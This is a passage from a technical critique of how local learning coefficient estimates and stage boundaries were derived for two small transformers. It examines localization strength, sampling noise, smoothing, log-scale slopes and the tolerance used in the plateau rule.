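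One way to check for error from a nonzero gradient is to measure the gradient at every checkpoint and calculate the error. Another is to repeat the estimates with a larger γ, since doubling γ halves this error on a straight slope. The second check is harder to interpret because γ also affects the estimate at a true minimum.

### The strength of the pull

A direction with curvature h contributes half its proper share to the estimate when nβh equals γ. The ratio γ/nβ therefore acts as a soft cutoff, and the estimate mostly counts directions with curvature above it. The cutoff is 4.6 for the language model and 0.2 for the regression model.

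The stages may depend on γ, because training changes the curvatures. If the curvatures were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in γ would remove about the same number of directions, and the estimate would fall linearly with log γ. If the slope were also the same at every checkpoint, increasing γ would lower the estimate equally throughout training and leave the stages unchanged.

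For example, suppose a network uses ten directions of curvature 2 at one checkpoint and six directions of curvature 10 at a later one, so the theoretical LLC falls from 5 to 3. The table gives the estimates that perfect sampling would produce with nβ at 21.7, the value used for the language model.

| Localization strength γ | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
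| 1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | fall |
| 43.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | none |
| 100 | 1.5 | 2.1 | rise |

The simplification would appear as an increase in complexity at γ = 100, the value used for the language model, but as a fall from 4.5 to 2.9 with the regression model's settings. It is therefore less certain for the language model whether the theoretical LLC rises or falls during a stage. The published stage tables use only one set of settings for each model. Repeating the sampling at three or four values of γ would show whether the stage boundaries move.

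### A loss that is not a likelihood

Hoogland and colleagues obtained a proper likelihood for the regression model by drawing a random length for each sequence and scoring only the prediction at its end. The resulting loss matches the training loss when averaged over all possible data, so the theoretical LLC is the same for both. The two losses differ only on a finite set of samples, which is what the estimator uses.

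The comparison covered only selected checkpoints. The one clear difference was at the last checkpoint, where the training loss gave a higher estimate than the proper likelihood. This matters for LR5 because the net rise over that stage is only 3.56. With a proper likelihood, the curve might end flat, and the boundary at step 320,000 would then mark the end of a fall rather than a trough.

### Sampling noise and the size of the falls

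The ten chains at one checkpoint of the regression model differ considerably, but averages over ten chains differ much less. When Hoogland and colleagues repeated the estimation with different random seeds, the estimates had a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training.

The change over a stage is the difference between two estimates. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is 4.2 times the square root of 2, or about 5.9.

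| Stage | Change in estimated LLC | Change divided by 5.9 |
|---|---|---|
| LR1 | +21.4 | 3.6 |
| LR2 | +149 | 25 |
| LR3 | −12.3 | 2.1 |
| LR4 | −44.1 | 7.4 |
| LR5 | +3.56 | 0.6 |

By this comparison, the fall in LR4 is far too large to be noise, the fall in LR3 is probably real, and the rise in LR5 could easily be chance. The comparison is rough because the figure of 4.2 is an average, and the error may be larger at some checkpoints than at others. It also uses only the two ends of each stage, which determine a trend less well than all the stage's checkpoints together.

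Because the random seeds are fixed, neighbouring estimates share some of their error, and the shared part cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the errors at the two ends of a stage had a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference would drop from 5.9 to 1.9. But LR3 lasts 86,000 steps, and the same noise has different effects on weights that have changed that much. The error may then drift slowly along the curve and look like a real trend, so a smooth curve doesn't prove that the estimates are precise. Estimating the whole curve with several sampler seeds and applying the cutting rule to each version would show how far each boundary moves.

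The comparison cannot be made in the same way for LM3, because the notes to the language model's curve contain no figure corresponding to 4.2, only a remark that the noise is high late in training. If the estimates are independent, each would need a standard deviation of no more than 0.56 for the fall of 1.57 to be at least two standard deviations. That corresponds to an error of 0.026 nats in the excess loss.

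Hoogland and colleagues trained the language model five times in all, and LM3 appeared in every run, which is the better evidence that the stage is not noise. Random sampling errors are unlikely to produce the same short drop five times, but a systematic error could, because the gradient and the curvatures presumably develop in much the same way in every run.

### Tests on networks with known coefficients

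The proofs that the algorithm diverges on degenerate losses matter less for this application than they seem to. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N. With two or more layers, the gradient therefore grows faster than linearly with distance, which is enough to make the full-data version of the algorithm diverge.

With the loss w⁴, for example, one step without the pull and the noise multiplies w by 1 − 2ηnβw². At the language model's settings, this brings w closer to zero as long as |w| is below about 6.8. Starting from 7, the next values are about −7.9, 13 and −91, and the chain never returns. A chain that runs forever will eventually jump past 6.8, which is why the method fails in the limit. But with γ at 100, samples have a standard deviation of only 0.1 even in a flat direction, so a short chain has practically no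 chance of getting that far.

Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore argue that researchers should judge a sampler by whether it correctly describes the neighbourhood of one minimum, not by whether it would eventually explore the whole landscape. Their 2025 benchmark uses deep linear networks whose layers all have the same width. Unlike the earlier tests by Lau and colleagues, it can generate minima of different degeneracy within the same network. This makes it more relevant to the stage studies, because it tests whether the estimator can distinguish between different weights in a single architecture.

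The most accurate sampler is SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and takes smaller steps for weights whose gradients are large. In plain SGLD, which produced the stage curves of Hoogland and colleagues, the steepest direction limits the step size for all weights, so the sampler moves slowly along flat directions. Adapting the step size to each weight only partly solves this problem, since a steep direction usually involves many weights at once.

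Cullen and colleagues tested the estimates on their modular-addition networks, which are not linear. The final estimates grew linearly with the prime p and with network width, as their formula predicts. This test would not have revealed an error that multiplied every estimate by the same factor.

They also tracked the LLC during training, for 100 random seeds with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units. On average, the estimate peaked before the networks generalized, then declined. The trace of the Hessian, which they estimated from 100 random vectors without a sampling chain, followed nearly the same course until the end of the transition, so the peak is less likely to come from the sampler. The trace then rose while the estimated LLC kept falling, much as in the regression model during LR4. They sampled with DevInterp, software from Timaeus, so the study isn't an independent check of the code.

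Neither study re-estimated the stage curve of either transformer. The benchmark covers minima with known coefficients, whereas the stage studies use checkpoints from the middle of training. The grokking study follows training, but in another kind of network and without applying the plateau rule. A direct test would run the preconditioned sampler on the language model's saved checkpoints and compare the resulting stage boundaries with the original ones.

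### Checkpoint spacing and smoothing

Even with perfect estimates, the stages would depend on how a researcher cuts the curve.

The spacing between checkpoints limits how short a stage can be and still be detected. The language model has one checkpoint for every ten steps on average, and the regression model has one for every 2,600. Evenly spaced checkpoints would have left none within LR1, which lasts 1,000 steps, so the regression model's checkpoints must be denser early in training. A brief plateau is therefore easier to miss late in the run.

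Smoothing is unavoidable because the rule uses slopes, which magnify noise. Two independent estimates with a standard deviation of 4.2, taken at steps 10 per cent apart, give a slope with a standard deviation of about 62 per unit of log t (the natural logarithm of the step number). The average slopes of the regression model's stages from LR2 onwards are smaller than this, between −47 and +40. Without smoothing, or noise shared between neighbouring estimates, the curve would have spurious peaks and troughs everywhere.

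Too much smoothing merges real features. LM3 is the most vulnerable stage because its boundaries, a peak and a trough, are only 2,000 steps apart. If the curve there is shaped like a cubic, averaging it over a bell-shaped window moves the boundaries closer together. A window with a standard deviation of 600 steps would shift them from 6,500 and 8,500 to 6,700 and 8,300. At 1,000 steps they would meet and vanish, leaving one long rise from step 900 to step 17,000. An estimation error that increased by about 2.4 over those 2,000 steps would also remove them. Hoogland and colleagues used a Gaussian process, which is not exactly such a window, and they describe their smoothing as light, but in principle heavier smoothing with their method would also erase LM3.

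### Steps or the logarithm of steps

On a log scale, the slope is the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number t. Because t is positive, the slope is zero at the same steps on both scales, so peaks and troughs do not move, provided the smoothed curve is the same. A pause in a rise can move, because the rule places it where the slope is smallest, and multiplying by t shifts that point.

Suppose the slope measured against training step is smallest at step 900 and rises like a parabola on both sides, doubling within 450 steps. Measured against the logarithm of the step, the slope has its minimum at step 750 instead. If the original slope took more than about 520 steps to double, there would be no minimum on the log scale, and the boundary would disappear.

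The log scale can also create a pause. In this example, the ordinary slope falls steadily throughout:

| Step | Rise per step | Slope with respect to log t |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.0200 | 6.0 |
| 900 | 0.0040 | 3.6 |
| 2,700 | 0.0022 | 6.0 |

This curve rises quickly and then bends into a slower, nearly steady rise when plotted against steps, but it pauses at step 900 when plotted against log t. The first boundary in each transformer may be a bend like this. The language model's estimated LLC rises by an average of 29 per thousand steps before step 900 and by 4 after it. The regression model's rate drops from 21 to 4 at step 1,000. A researcher who worked with steps rather than log t might find no plateau at either point.

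### Boundaries that rest on the tolerance

Four of the eight boundaries are pauses in a continuing rise or fall.

| Boundary | Step | Change per 1,000 steps before | Change per 1,000 steps after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 to LM2 | 900 | +29 | +4.0 |
| LM4 to LM5 | 17,000 | +1.0 | +0.05 |
| LR1 to LR2 | 1,000 | +21 | +3.8 |
| LR3 to LR4 | 126,000 | −0.14 | −0.23 |

The slope cannot change sign at these points. If it did, the curve would reverse direction and would have to reverse again to produce the net change in the table, which would add another boundary. The slope must therefore either touch zero without crossing it or come close without reaching it. Touching zero exactly is unstable, because the slightest change in slope either removes the zero or replaces it with two, at a peak and a trough. So in practice, all four boundaries depend on the tolerance.

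Hoogland and colleagues explain the tolerance in their general description of the rule, but they do not give its value there. Their comment on the language model's slope plot also describes the boundaries as places where the slope crosses zero. According to the signs in the stage table, this is true only at steps 6,500 and 8,500. Readers need the plots or the published code to find out how close the slope comes to zero at the other boundaries. Repeating the cut with a range of tolerances would show which of the four pauses depends least on the tolerance chosen.

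A tolerance can cause trouble in LM5, where the average slope with respect to log t is only 1.6, compared with about 12 in LM4. If the tolerance is higher than LM5's typical slope, any small dip in that slope counts as a boundary. This could explain why the rule divided LM5 further in three of the five runs. Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from those divisions because the estimates are so noisy late in training.

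Setting the tolerance to zero would give each model three stages, with boundaries at steps 6,500 and 8,500 for the language model and 40,000 and 320,000 for the regression model. This stricter rule would not necessarily keep the better-supported boundaries. It would drop the language model's boundary at step 900, where the bigram score reaches its minimum and the positional embedding begins to matter, but keep the two around LM3, which depend on a fall of 1.57.
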